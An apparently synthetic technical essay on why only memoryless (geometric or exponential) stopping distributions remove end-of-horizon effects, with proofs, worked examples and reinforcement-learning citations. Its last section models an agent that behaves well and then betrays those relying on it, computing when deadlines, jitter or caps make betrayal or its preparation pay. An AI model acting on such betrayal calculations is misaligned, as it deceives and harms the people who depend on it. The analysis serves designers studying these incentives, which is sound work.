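# Why only memoryless stopping distributions remove end-of-horizon effects

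## End-of-horizon effects, stopping distributions and hazard rates

An agent that knows when its task will end often acts differently near the end than it did earlier. Suppose that at every step of a run, an agent may buy one machine for 3 units, and each machine yields 1 unit at every later step until the run stops. With ten steps left, counting the present one, a new machine will yield nine units, six more than its price, so the agent buys. With one step left, a new machine would yield nothing, so the agent keeps its 3 units. The price, the yield per step and the agent's preferences are the same at both moments, so the change in behavior is due only to the time left. The agent buys while five or more steps remain, is indifferent at four, and doesn't buy at three or fewer.

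The vocabulary for such cases comes from the theory of sequential decisions and from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents that learn by trial and error. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) set out the standard model in *Reinforcement Learning*. At each step the agent observes the *state* of its environment, chooses an *action* and receives a number, the *reward*. The action also affects the next state. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the environment is stationary, meaning that the probabilities of state transitions and rewards do not change over time. This assumption matters because rising prices, for example, would give an agent a reason to take time into account that is unrelated to the end of the horizon.

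The *horizon* is the step at which the run ends, and it may be fixed or random. A *stationary policy* picks an action based only on the current state, regardless of the step. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) calls such a policy static and contrasts it with a dynamic policy, which may use a different rule at each step. An *end-of-horizon effect* is a change in behaviour that occurs because the end is near or more likely, with everything else the same. One example is the machine buyer's switch from buying to keeping its money.

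An agent can also switch from one goal to another as the horizon approaches. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, describe an office robot with empty hands, a pending request for coffee and mail waiting for delivery. The robot earns 3 for each step on which no coffee request is pending and 1 for each step on which no mail is waiting. Mail delivery always succeeds, while each attempt to deliver coffee succeeds with probability 0.3. The robot's best action in this same state depends on how many steps are left. With three steps left, it should fetch coffee, for an expected reward of 2.43 against 2.0 for mail, since it will have two attempts at delivery. With two steps left, it should pick up the mail, for a certain reward of 1 against an expected 0.9 for coffee. With one step left, no action can increase its reward.

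Agents also learn such switches without anyone programming them. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) gave learning agents the remaining time as an input. In their "Last Moment" problem, an agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a reward of −1 at every step afterwards. The best policy is to stay until the final step and then jump, which an agent can learn if it sees the time left. In another experiment, a simulated hopping robot learned to hop efficiently and then fall forwards as time ran out, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The fall gained the robot some distance but would have left it lying on the floor if the run had continued.

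Agents that could not see the time left had no way to learn the late jump, but hiding the clock is a weak remedy. Pardo and colleagues point out that an agent can count the steps if the time limit never varies. The early steps of a run also give little warning, because an observer who sees only a stationary phase sees no sign of the later behaviour. *A Demon that remembers* (2026), a study of an agent in quantum thermodynamics, divides the best policy for a finite run into a stationary phase far from the end and a non-stationary phase close to it. *Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems* (2026) makes the same division and attributes it to "boundary effects", which arise even when transition probabilities and rewards never change.

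### Random endings and their hazard rates

A more promising remedy lets the agent keep its clock and makes the ending random. A *stopping distribution* gives the probability of ending at each possible step, independent of what the agent does. Many random endings do depend on what the agent does. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte, 2025) deals mainly with runs that stop when the agent reaches a terminal state, such as a robot arriving at its target. The length of such a run depends on the policy, so the agent can hasten or delay the end, which gives it a further reason to change its behaviour.

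Let T be the horizon, and suppose that the agent still acts and collects its reward at step T. Belzunce, Martínez-Riquelme and Pereda (2022), in *Sufficient Conditions for Some Stochastic Orders of Discrete Random Variables*, give the two definitions that matter most, which come from the study of how long devices last. The *survival probability* is the chance that the run reaches step t at all:

S_t = P(T ≥ t)

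The *hazard rate* is the chance that the run ends at step t, given that it has lasted until then:

h_t = P(T = t | T ≥ t) = P(T = t) / S_t

The *continuation probability* is one minus the hazard rate. To reach step t, a run must continue at every earlier step, so S_t is the product (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2)…(1 − h_{t−1}). The hazard rates and the stopping distribution therefore determine each other.

The hazard rate at a step is the probability that the run ends there, given that it has lasted that long, which differs from the plain probability of ending at that step. Suppose a designer shuffles ten cards, one of them marked, turns over one card at each step and ends the run when the marked card appears. At the start, each step has a 1/10 probability of being the last. But an agent still running after nine cards knows that the tenth is marked. The hazard rate rises from 1/10 at the first step to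 1/9 at the second, and reaches 1 at the tenth. This is an example of a *jittered deadline*, a scheduled end that the designer shifts by a random amount within a known window. Belzunce and colleagues note that if there is a last possible step, the hazard rate at that step is 1. The designer therefore cannot avoid a hazard rate of 1 by changing the probabilities within the window.

The table compares a fixed end at step 10, a uniform window over steps 1 to 10, a geometric schedule with a hazard rate of 0.1, and a heavy-tailed schedule with a survival probability of 1/t². The last column gives the expected number of steps after the current one.

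| Schedule | Hazard rate | At steps 1, 5 and 10 | Expected further steps at steps 1, 5 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed end | 0 until the last step, then 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 9, 5, 0 |
| Uniform window of m steps | 1/m, 1/(m−1), …, 1/2, 1 | 0.10, 0.17, 1 | 4.5, 2.5, 0 |
| Geometric | constant at h | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 9, 9, 9 |
| Heavy-tailed, with survival t^(−k) | 1 − (t/(t+1))^k, falling towards 0 | 0.75, 0.31, 0.17 | 0.6, 4.5, 9.5 |

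A purchase is worthwhile for the machine buyer only if it expects more than three further steps. With a fixed end, it buys at steps 1 and 5 but not at step 10. Under the uniform window, it has stopped buying by step 5. The heavy-tailed schedule reverses the pattern, and the buyer refuses at step 1 but buys at steps 5 and 10. It makes the same choice at all three steps only under the geometric schedule.

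In the row for the fixed end, the hazard rate is 0 at both step 1 and step 5, yet the expected time left falls from nine steps to five. A planning agent's choices depend on all the hazard rates still to come, so a rate that has been constant so far does little to rule out end-of-horizon effects. The same problem arises with a *capped geometric schedule*, which has a constant hazard rate until a fixed last step, when the run is certain to end.

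### Memorylessness

To get a constant hazard rate, the designer can replace the cards with a biased coin. At each step the coin lands on "stop" with probability h and on "continue" otherwise. A run that has survived nine tosses faces the tenth with exactly the same coin. (Returning the card to the pack and reshuffling after every draw would do equally well.) Time already survived says nothing about time left, and a stopping distribution with this property is *memoryless*. In symbols, for all s and t:

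P(T > s + t | T > s) = P(T > t)

Setting t = 1 in the equation makes the chance of surviving the next step the same after any number of steps, so the hazard rate is constant. Conversely, a constant hazard rate h makes both sides equal to (1 − h)^t. Memorylessness and a constant hazard rate are therefore equivalent, and in discrete time only the geometric distribution has them. Its continuous-time counterpart is the exponential distribution. Siegrist (2008), in *Constant Rate Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets*, treats the constant rate as the defining feature of both distributions, and Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the exponential as the only memoryless distribution in continuous time.

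The unconditional probability of ending at a given step falls geometrically. With a constant hazard rate of h = 0.1, a run has a 10% chance of ending at step 1 and, as seen from the start, about a 3.9% chance of ending at step 10. The second figure is lower only because fewer runs reach step 10, and those that do still have a 10% chance of ending there.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies the same mathematics to the failure of AI agents on software and research tasks. If an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a human would need for the task, it has a half-life, like a radioactive isotope. Ord stresses that the half-life is the median time left from any starting moment, which is possible only for an exponential curve. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work therefore has a 25% chance of getting through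 both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord presents the constant hazard rate as a rough fit for the AI agents. Human success on the same tasks declined more slowly as tasks got longer. Humans succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. From there, a constant hazard rate would predict about 6% success at twelve hours, but humans still succeeded on more than 20%. This slower decline is characteristic of a falling hazard rate, though Ord warns that pooling people of different ability could produce the same curve.

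### What an agent can infer from having survived

A falling hazard rate creates end-of-horizon effects as well as a rising one, because it makes elapsed time just as informative about when the end will come. An agent that is still running should conclude that the end is nearer than it was if the rate is rising, and probably further off if the rate is falling. The falling case is often overlooked because the end becomes less and less likely at each next step, so the agent can seem to have no approaching end to react to.

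In reliability theory, a lifetime has an *increasing failure rate* when the continuation probability shrinks from step to step, and a *decreasing failure rate* when it grows (*Reliability study of proportional odds family of discrete distributions*, 2017). *Analysis of Count Data by Transmuted Geometric Distribution* (2016) describes a family of distributions with an adjustable parameter α. The hazard rate rises when α is between −1 and 0, falls when α is between 0 and 1, and is constant only at 0 and 1. If α is even slightly above or below 0, the elapsed time therefore gives some information, though only a little, about when the process will stop.

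Falling hazard rates also appear in models of real lifetimes. Lindy's law holds that a technology's expected future life grows in proportion to its present age, and *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) derives from it a power-law distribution of lifetimes, like the one in the heavy-tailed row of the table. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) compares power-law survival, under which a species' prospects improve with age, with memoryless extinction, and finds that the even-toed hoofed mammals fit the memoryless pattern.

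A falling hazard rate moves the problem to the start of the run. Under the heavy-tailed schedule, the machine buyer is short-sighted in its first steps, when the run is most likely to end, and becomes willing to invest once the run has lasted a while. This is still an end-of-horizon effect by the definition above.

### Two things that people mean by removing end effects

Someone may propose a random ending to make the agent's behaviour independent of the clock or to eliminate short-term behaviour. A schedule can achieve either without the other.

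Under a constant hazard rate h, the machine buyer expects (1 − h)/h further steps, however long the run has lasted. It always buys at h = 0.1, when it expects nine further steps, and never buys at h = 0.5, when it expects one. At h = 0.5 it behaves throughout the run as an agent with a fixed deadline would two steps from the end. Its choice changes at h = 1/4, where it expects 3 further steps. This rate is the *critical hazard* for the purchase, written h*. Above the critical hazard, a given short-term action, here keeping the 3 units, is better than waiting for the later payoff. Other decisions have other critical hazards, so the same agent may be patient about one thing and impatient about another for as long as it runs.

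With a fixed end at step 1,000, the agent buys machines for more than 99% of the run and refuses only in the last few steps. A distant deadline therefore works very well if the aim is only to make short-term behaviour rare. But it does not reduce the behaviour's dependence on the clock, and anyone who knows the deadline can predict when the behaviour will change.

The thesis is only about how an agent's behavior depends on elapsed time. Suppose that the environment is stationary and that the agent cannot influence the stopping distribution. Then a constant hazard rate above zero guarantees that every decision problem has an optimal stationary policy, and no other stopping distribution guarantees this. In expectation, such an ending is equivalent to an endless run with constant discounting of later rewards, a result that Ribera Borrell and colleagues trace to Derman in 1970. Other distributions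 can still work in particular problems. If the machines were free, for example, the agent could buy at every step under all four schedules in the table without loss. A designer may therefore be able to use a schedule that is not memoryless, but only if they know exactly which choices the agent will face.

The proofs come first, then calculations of how behaviour changes under schedules that do not meet the condition, then models of agents that must form beliefs about an unknown ending rate. Game theory follows, because a commonly known last round can make cooperation break down in that round and then in each earlier one, a process called *unravelling*. The remaining evidence comes from laboratory experiments, markets that close at a random moment, and tests of AI agents.

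## Proofs about which stopping distributions keep the best policy constant

A planning agent can find its best policy by working out how much reward it can still expect from each state. Let V_t(s) be the highest expected total reward from step t onwards, for an agent that is still running and is in state s. An action a earns r(s, a) at once. The run then ends with probability h_t. Otherwise the agent moves to a new state s′, from which it can expect at most V_{t+1}(s′). The result is the *optimality equation*:

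V_t(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + (1 − h_t) E V_{t+1}(s′)]

Here E is the average over the possible next states. Iida and Mori's *Markov Decision Processes with Random Horizon* (1996) derives a slightly more general version, in which stopping can itself bring a penalty. If there is a last possible step, the agent can solve the equation backwards from it. The continuation probability there is zero, so the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward, and the value of each earlier step follows from the value of the next.

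In a stationary environment, elapsed time can affect the best action only through the current hazard rate h_t and the later hazard rates that go into V_{t+1}.

The same problem can also be written as an endless run with discounting. The reward at step t counts only if the run gets that far, which happens with probability S_t whatever the agent does. The expected total is therefore the sum of the expected rewards at all steps, each weighted by S_t. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (Mandal, Radanović and colleagues, 2023) uses this equivalence for every stopping distribution with a finite mean. Conversely, any weights that start at 1, never increase and have a finite sum correspond to some stopping distribution. The ratio of each weight to the one before it is S_{t+1}/S_t, or 1 − h_t, which is the factor in the optimality equation.

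### A constant hazard rate is enough

If the hazard rate is always h, the weights are 1, 1 − h, (1 − h)² and so on, the same as in ordinary discounting with a discount factor of 1 − h. An agent with a 10% chance of stopping at each step therefore values later rewards exactly as an agent that never stops and has a discount factor of 0.9 would. Ribera Borrell and colleagues prove this in a few lines. They add up the rewards for each possible last step, weight each sum by that step's probability, and reverse the order of summation, so that each reward is multiplied by the probability that the run lasts long enough to include it. They cite Derman's 1970 work and section 5.3 of Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes.

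The optimality equation now loses its time subscripts:

V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + (1 − h) E V(s′)]

We can drop the subscripts because an agent in state s faces the same rewards, transitions and distribution of remaining steps whenever it reaches s. If the rewards are bounded and h is above zero, this equation has exactly one bounded solution. Suppose there were two, and let d be the largest difference between them in any state. Putting them into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most (1 − h)d. But the right-hand side returns each solution unchanged, so d is at most (1 − h)d and must be zero.

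With a finite set of actions, the agent can pick one in each state that attains the maximum. This rule does not depend on time and earns V(s), so it is an optimal stationary policy. Optimal policies need not all be stationary, because if two actions tie, an agent could alternate between them over time and lose nothing.

For other stopping distributions, a single equation is not enough. Mandal and colleagues obtain an infinite chain of equations, one for each step. Their learning algorithm cuts the chain off where the remaining weights are small, and keeps a separate table of action values for every step up to that point.

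### Any change in the hazard rate matters to some decision

The converse needs only one simple decision problem. At each step, an offer arrives with probability 1/2, until the agent has received one. The agent can take 1 unit immediately or wait one step for x units, and no other rewards are available. Waiting pays only if the run continues, so the agent should wait when

(1 − h_t) x > 1

The offer arrives at random so that the agent can face the same choice at any step the run can reach. Suppose that two of these steps, t and u, have different hazard rates, with h_t the lower. Let x lie strictly between 1/(1 − h_t) and 1/(1 − h_u), or anywhere above 1/(1 − h_t) if h_u is 1. The agent should then wait at step t and take the single unit at step u, though it is in the same state at both. Both preferences are strict, so any stationary policy, even a randomized one, does worse than the best policy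 at one or both steps.

The uniform window over steps 1 to 10 has a hazard rate of 1/10 at step 1 and 1/6 at step 5. With x = 1.15, waiting is worth 1.035 at step 1 and about 0.958 at step 5, so the agent should wait at step 1 but not at step 5.

A stopping distribution can therefore guarantee an optimal stationary policy for every decision problem only if the hazard rate is the same at every step the run can reach. However, the agent may gain very little by basing its choices on the current step. In this problem, an agent that always waits loses 0.042 when the offer arrives at step 5, and one that never waits loses 0.035 when it arrives at step 1. These two losses always add up to (h_u − h_t)x, so the incentive to take the step into account is slight when the two hazard rates are nearly equal.

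*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses almost the same choice, between one reward at one time and another reward later, to prove a theorem about *time consistency*. A time-consistent agent carries out its earlier plans when the time comes, which is a weaker property than having a best policy that is the same at every step. Any agent that maximises expected total reward under a known stopping distribution is time-consistent, because surviving to step k divides all the remaining weights by the same number, S_k. Under the uniform window, the agent knows from the start that it would wait at step 1 and refuse to wait at step 5, and it follows this plan. The paper gives a fixed lifetime as an example of time-consistent discounting.

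Adding a second condition, that the weight on a reward depends only on how far off it is, gives geometric discounting. The original result is credited to Strotz (1955). Millner and Heal (2018) separate three properties that economists often run together. Preferences are time-consistent if the ranking of two dated rewards stays the same as the dates approach, time-invariant if they do not depend on the calendar date, and stationary if delaying both rewards equally leaves their ranking unchanged. Any two of these properties imply the third. A known random ending already gives time consistency, so adding either of the other two forces a constant hazard rate.

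### From a constant hazard rate to a formula

Let G(t) be the probability that the run lasts longer than t. Memorylessness then takes the form

G(s + t) = G(s) G(t)

In discrete time, setting s = 1 repeatedly gives G(t) = G(1)^t, which equals (1 − h)^t. The probability of ending at exactly step t is therefore (1 − h)^(t−1) h, the geometric distribution.

In continuous time, the equation must also hold for fractional times. Splitting one unit of time into m equal parts gives G(1/m)^m = G(1), so G(1/m) is the m-th root of G(1), and G(n/m) = G(1)^(n/m) for every fraction n/m. Because G never increases and every time has fractions arbitrarily close to it on both sides, the same formula holds at all times. If the run neither ends at once nor lasts forever, G(1) lies strictly between 0 and 1. Setting λ = −ln G(1) then gives G(t) = e^(−λt), so the stopping time is exponentially distributed.

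Schultheis and colleagues derive the continuous-time optimality equation for a general hazard rate α(t). It differs from the standard equation by replacing a constant with α(t) and adding a term for the rate at which a state's value changes with time. When the hazard rate is constant and the environment is stationary, the added term is zero, and the best action depends only on the state.

### A change after the first step

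Iida and Mori give an example in which one early change in the hazard rate makes every stationary policy suboptimal. There are two states. In state 1, the agent can stay and earn 1, or move to state 2 and earn nothing at that step. In state 2, it can earn 2 at every step by staying. The run has a 3/5 chance of ending at each of the first two steps and a 2/5 chance at every later step. A reward counts only if the run survives the step at which the agent earns it.

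The agent starts in state 1. It has a 0.4 chance of surviving the first step and a 0.16 chance of surviving the first two. From the third step on, the survival chances are 0.096, 0.0576 and so on, which add up to 0.24. The table shows these figures multiplied by the rewards.

| Policy | Step 1 | Step 2 | Steps 3 onwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay in state 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
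| Move at once | 0 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Stay once, then move | 0.40 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.88 |

The agent gives up 1 unit when it moves and earns 1 extra unit at each later step that counts. If it survives step 1, it can expect exactly one more such step, so moving immediately is no better than never moving. If it survives step 2, it can expect 1.5 more, so moving then is profitable. The best policy is to stay at step 1 and move at step 2, even though the agent is in state 1 both times.

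The best action changes at step 2, exactly when the hazard rate in the sense used above changes, although the example's ending chance is still 3/5 at that step. The two rates differ because Iida and Mori don't count a reward earned at the step where the run ends, whereas the optimality equation above does. The first survival chance of 2/5 therefore multiplies every payoff equally and affects no decision. Without it, the example has a hazard rate of 3/5 at step 1 and 2/5 from step 2 onwards.

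Randomising helps a little. Suppose that the agent stays in state 1 with the same probability p at every step. Goulionis (2010), in *An Algorithm to Obtain an Optimal Strategy for the Markov Decision Processes*, works through the same example and gives the expected reward as

2(10 − 5p − p²) / (5(5 − 3p))

This equals 0.80 for the two pure policies, p = 0 and p = 1. It peaks at about 0.83 when p = (5 − √10)/3, or about 0.61. The best stationary policy therefore earns about 6% less than a policy that uses the clock.

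### How far ahead the agent has to look

When there is no last possible step, the agent cannot solve the optimality equation by working backwards from the end. Iida and Mori show that it can still find its best first action by looking a finite distance ahead. They consider a shortened problem that keeps the original ending probabilities but ignores all rewards after step n. By their planning-horizon theorem, there is some number L such that, for every n above L, any first action that is best in the shortened problem is also best in the full one. The details of the stopping distribution beyond that point do not affect the first decision. The theorem holds if there are finitely many states and actions, the rewards are bounded and the expected horizon is finite.

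The rewards after step n are worth at most the largest possible reward times the expected number of steps after n. If the expected horizon is finite, this bound shrinks to zero as n grows. Because there are finitely many first actions, every suboptimal one falls short of the best by at least some fixed amount. Once the bound is less than half that amount, ignoring the later rewards cannot make a worse action look best. Iida and Mori's algorithm increases n until the best first action leads every other by more than twice the bound.

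In the two-state example, the first seven steps are enough to determine the best first action. The expected total reward after step 7 is at most 0.037, while staying at step 1 is better than moving by 0.08. A designer could change the ending probabilities after step 7 in any way that kept this later total below 0.08, and the agent would still begin by staying.

Iida and Mori also apply the algorithm to a shop that sells a product with an uncertain lifetime. Demand averages 7 units per period. With an expected lifetime of three periods, the shop has to look 11 to 15 periods ahead to settle its first order. The best first order also depends on the spread of the lifetime, and falls from 8 units to 5 when the standard deviation rises from 0.6 to 1.0 times the mean. In their most spread-out distributions, the product is quite likely to disappear almost at once, and the best first order is 5 units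 whatever the mean.

The theorem covers one decision at a time. The agent can apply it again at the next step, but parts of the distribution that were too remote to matter before may matter then. *Turnpikes and Random Walk* (2021) gives a related result for an agent with a constant discount factor and a fixed last step. Except in a final stretch, the agent chooses among the actions that would be best in an endless run, and the length of this stretch does not depend on the length of the run. Within the final stretch, its best action can change from step to step. A capped geometric schedule is a problem of this kind, with 1 − h as the discount factor, so a later cap postpones the end-of-horizon effects without shortening them. If two actions tie in the endless problem, even a very distant end can make one of them better.

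### Where other distributions also work

The converse proof uses a decision problem that depends on the stopping distribution. If the problem is fixed in advance, distributions that aren't memoryless may also have an optimal stationary policy. The clearest case is a problem in which one stationary policy is best for every fixed deadline. That policy is also best under any stopping distribution, because the expected reward under a random ending is an average of the expected rewards under fixed deadlines, weighted by the probability of each deadline. Iida and Mori's example is such a problem for an agent that starts in state 2, because staying there is best however long the run lasts.

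A varying hazard rate can also leave the best policy unchanged if it never crosses a point at which the best action changes. An agent that can have 1 unit now or 2 units at the next step should wait whenever the hazard rate is below 1/2, so a rate that varies between 0.1 and 0.3 does not affect the choice. Gan and colleagues prove that, in a problem with finitely many states and actions, the set of best policies changes at only finitely many constant discount factors. This is because the value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor, and two different ratios of this kind can be equal at only finitely many points. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes the same structure as a division of the discount factors from 0 to 1 into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal stationary policy.

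The segments describe agents whose discount factor stays constant, so a hazard rate that varies within a segment can still change the best policy. An agent with a random ending weights later rewards by the actual sequence of hazard rates, and the order of these rates can matter. Suppose that a deal gives rewards of 1 now, −10 at the next step and 20 at the step after that. At any constant hazard rate between 0.4 and 0.6, its expected value is positive, from 0.2 at the highest rate to 2.2 at the lowest. But if the hazard rate is 0.4 now and 0.6 at the next step, the expected value is 1 − 6 + 4.8, or −0.2. If the rates alternate between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent should therefore refuse the deal at every other step. Small enough changes around a constant rate don't change the best policy if the best action in each state is better than the others by a clear margin.

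Agents with neither a clock nor a memory are another exception, because they must use the same action probabilities every time they are in a given state, whatever the stopping distribution. In the two-state example, such an agent can expect at most 0.83, the value of the best randomised stationary policy. The exception no longer applies if the agent has even a slight memory, since an agent that remembers having stayed once knows that it should now move.

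A stationary policy can also be optimal when the chance of ending depends on the state. Suppose a robot has a 20% chance of breaking down at each step outdoors and a 5% chance indoors. Its chance of breaking down changes over time as it moves, but it faces the same situation whenever it is outdoors. Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, let the discount factor depend on the time, the state, the action and the next state. In general, the best policy then needs a separate rule for each step, but one rule is enough if the environment is stationary and the discount factors are below 1 and independent of time. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) obtains the standard optimality results for discount factors of this kind if they all stay below some bound less than 1. *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping,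 and State-Dependent Discounting* (2026) cites similar results for games between several players.

The agent can influence these endings, so they do not come from a stopping distribution as defined here. This influence gives the robot a reason to stay indoors that it would not otherwise have. Some designers want this incentive. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a geometric ending that the agent cannot influence with a survival process that depends on the agent's states and actions. If the survival process fails, the agent gets no credit for later rewards.

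The theorem also assumes that any discounting by the agent is constant. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Discount Factors and Random Horizon* (Ilhuicatzi-Roldán, Cruz-Suárez and Chávez-Rodríguez, 2017) shows that the agent's discount factor and the continuation probability enter the optimality equation only as a product. A hazard rate of 0.1 with a discount factor of 0.8 gives a product of 0.72, and so does a hazard rate of 0.25 with a discount factor of 0.96. An agent could therefore ignore a rising hazard rate if it became more patient at the pace that kept the product constant. For the same reason, a constant hazard rate does not guarantee a constant best policy if the agent's patience changes with time. Growing patience cannot cancel out a jittered deadline, however, because the continuation probability at the last possible step is zero, which makes the product zero too.

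Some agents restart a fixed discount schedule at each step. *A Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Optimal Control Problem in an Infinite Time Horizon* (2025) notes that such agents are generally time-inconsistent unless the schedule is exponential. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that always cares only about the next two steps and can collect a slowly growing reward at any time. At each step it plans to collect at the next one, so it never collects. Its preferences look the same at every step, but no stopping distribution would produce them.

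The guarantee for constant hazard rates applies to agents that maximise expected reward, because a geometric ending is equivalent to discounting only in expectation. *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) studies agents that also care about risk. With a constant discount factor and finitely many states, these agents have an optimal policy that is stationary from some step onwards, but their early decisions may depend on the time step. With infinitely many states, they may have no such policy. Random endings raise a similar problem for an agent that wants the best chance of collecting at least 10 units. How much risk it should take depends on how much it has already collected, which usually increases with time. Its policy can be stationary only if the state includes this running total.

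## Calculations for jittered deadlines, capped lifetimes and changing hazard rates

Suppose an agent earns v for every step of good conduct and can betray whoever relies on it at any step. Betrayal earns it G once instead of that step's v, where G is larger than v, and permanently ends its income. The agent knows v, G and the stopping distribution, wants the highest expected total, and faces nobody who adapts to the schedule. These are strong assumptions, so the figures below are idealised and describe the incentives a schedule gives a single well-informed agent.

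At step t the agent can betray now or put betrayal off by one step. Putting it off earns v, but there is a chance h_t that the run ends before the agent can collect G. Waiting is therefore better when

v + (1 − h_t)G > G, or v > h_t G

The critical hazard for betrayal is h* = v/G. The calculations below use G = 20v, which gives h* = 0.05. At a hazard rate of 0.04, delaying betrayal by one step earns v and has an expected loss of 0.8v, so the agent does better to wait. At 0.06 the expected loss is 1.2v, so the agent does better to betray.

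### When one step of foresight is enough

This comparison covers a delay of one step only, and a longer delay might pay where a short one doesn't. A delay of n steps is a chain of n one-step delays, each of which counts only if the run gets that far. Its expected gain is the sum of the first n terms of

(v − h_t G) + (1 − h_t)(v − h_{t+1} G) + (1 − h_t)(1 − h_{t+1})(v − h_{t+2} G) + …

If the hazard rate is above h* now and never falls, every term is negative, and no delay is worthwhile. If the hazard rate is below h* now, the first term is positive, so the agent should wait at least one step and then compare again. The one-step comparison is therefore always right when the hazard rate is constant or rising.

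This is a case of a general theorem about when to stop. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of Thomas Ferguson's textbook on optimal stopping, calls a problem monotone if, once stopping is better than waiting one more step, it stays better whatever happens next. The idea comes from Chow and Robbins (1961). In a monotone problem with a last possible step, the one-step rule is optimal. Without a last step, the theorem also requires that cutting the problem off very late barely changes the best expected payoff, which is true here whenever the expected horizon is finite. Ano (2026), in *Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems*, extends the theory to agents that may stop several times. The one-step rule can then fail even if it is optimal for a single stop, but it remains optimal if the one-step comparison follows a path known in advance.

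The one-step look-ahead rule can err only by stopping too early. If stopping at the next step is better than stopping now, the agent is right to wait, whatever later steps offer. But an agent offered 1 now, 0 at the next step and 2 at the step after that would stop now under this rule and miss the 2. Falling hazard rates cause this kind of error.

### Fixed and jittered deadlines

With a fixed end at step 100, the agent loses nothing by delaying betrayal until the last step. In every run, it behaves well for 99 steps and then betrays, for a total of 119v, compared with 100v for behaving well throughout.

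If the end is equally likely to fall on any step in a window of 100, the hazard rate is 1/m when m possible final steps remain, counting the present one. This rate exceeds 0.05 once m is below 20, so the agent betrays when 19 possible final steps remain, and 19% of runs last that long. With a window of 1,000 steps, the agent also betrays when 19 remain, but only 1.9% of runs get that far.

The position of the window does not affect these percentages. If a designer schedules the end for about step 1,000 and lets it fall anywhere from step 951 to step 1,050, the hazard rate is zero before step 951, so the agent waits. It betrays at step 1,032, which 19% of runs reach, as before.

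Jitter also reduces what the agent gains by betraying. With 19 possible final steps remaining, the agent can expect ten more steps of income, so it gains 10v more by betraying than by continuing to behave well. At the start of a 100-step window, the expected gain from that later betrayal is 1.9v, a tenth of the 19v that betrayal adds under a fixed deadline. With the 1,000-step window, it is 0.19v.

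A narrow window doesn't reduce the number of betrayals. If the end falls within a window of ten steps, the hazard rate is already 0.1 when the window opens, so the agent betrays in every run, at the first step of the window instead of the last possible moment. The window must be wider than G/v steps to reduce the share of runs with a betrayal, and beyond that width, doubling the window roughly halves the share. For a share of 1%, the window in this example would have to be 1,900 steps wide.

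### A constant hazard rate is all or nothing

Under a geometric schedule with hazard rate h, a plan to betray at step k has an expected value of

v/h + (1 − h)^(k−1) (G − v/h)

The first part is the value of never betraying, since the agent can expect 1/h steps of income. The second part is the change from betraying, multiplied by the chance of reaching step k. If G is smaller than v/h, betrayal lowers the total at any step, so the agent never betrays. If G is larger, each step of delay reduces the expected gain from betraying, so the agent betrays at step 1. No value of h gives the agent a reason to behave well at first and betray later.

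With G = 20v, the agent betrays if its mean lifetime is below 20 steps. At a mean of 25 steps, good conduct throughout is worth 25v, so the agent refuses the 20v. At a mean of 16 steps, good conduct is worth only 16v, so the agent takes the 20v immediately. Shortening the mean from 21 steps to 19 raises the share of runs with a betrayal from zero to 100%, even though the agent's two options differ by only v in each case, or about 5% of its total. A designer who slightly underestimates G could therefore predict no betrayals and get one in every run.

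The parking problem in *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* also has an all-or-nothing solution. A driver is heading for a destination at an unknown distance, free parking spaces turn up at random along the road, and the driver wants to walk as little as possible. If the distance to the destination has an exponential distribution, the distance already driven gives no information about the distance left. A driver who expects the destination to be nearer than the next space should leave the car at the start and walk. Any other driver should pass every space until the destination appears, then take the next one. With a rising hazard rate, the driver may instead pass the early spaces and accept a later one.

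### A cap on a geometric schedule

A geometric run ends with probability one, as Ribera Borrell and colleagues note, but it can last arbitrarily long, so someone with a limited budget may add a cap. With h = 0.01 and a cap at step 500, the hazard rate stays below the critical 0.05 for 499 steps and then jumps to 1, so the agent betrays only at step 500. The chance of reaching that step is 0.99^499, or about 0.7%. Moving the cap to step 1,000 lowers the chance of reaching it to about 1 in 23,000.

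These probabilities are calculated at the start of the run. If the agent is still running at step 490, the chance of a betrayal is 90%, because the run only has to last ten more steps. The cap makes betrayal rare across all runs but nearly certain in the few long ones, which matters if the agent is also given the most to do in long runs.

The cap changes behaviour at a single step for a one-off betrayal that needs no preparation, but at more steps for slower plans. Suppose the agent can also spend v on an investment that returns 2v if the run is still going 50 steps later. Without a cap, the chance of lasting that long is 0.99^50, or 60.5%, so the investment has an expected return of 1.21v at every step and the agent always makes it. With a cap at step 500, the last investment that can mature is made at step 450. In general, a cap at step N rules out an investment that takes k steps to mature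 from step N − k + 1 onwards. For the 50-step investment this is step 451, which about 1.1% of runs reach. For a 200-step investment it is step 301, which 4.9% of runs reach.

Betrayals can also take time to prepare. If the agent needs 50 steps of preparation, which reduce its payoff by v in total, it will begin at step 450. It then has a 60.5% chance of reaching the cap, where betrayal adds 19v, so the expected gain is about 11.5v before subtracting the v lost to preparation. An observer could see the agent's behaviour change 50 steps before the cap.

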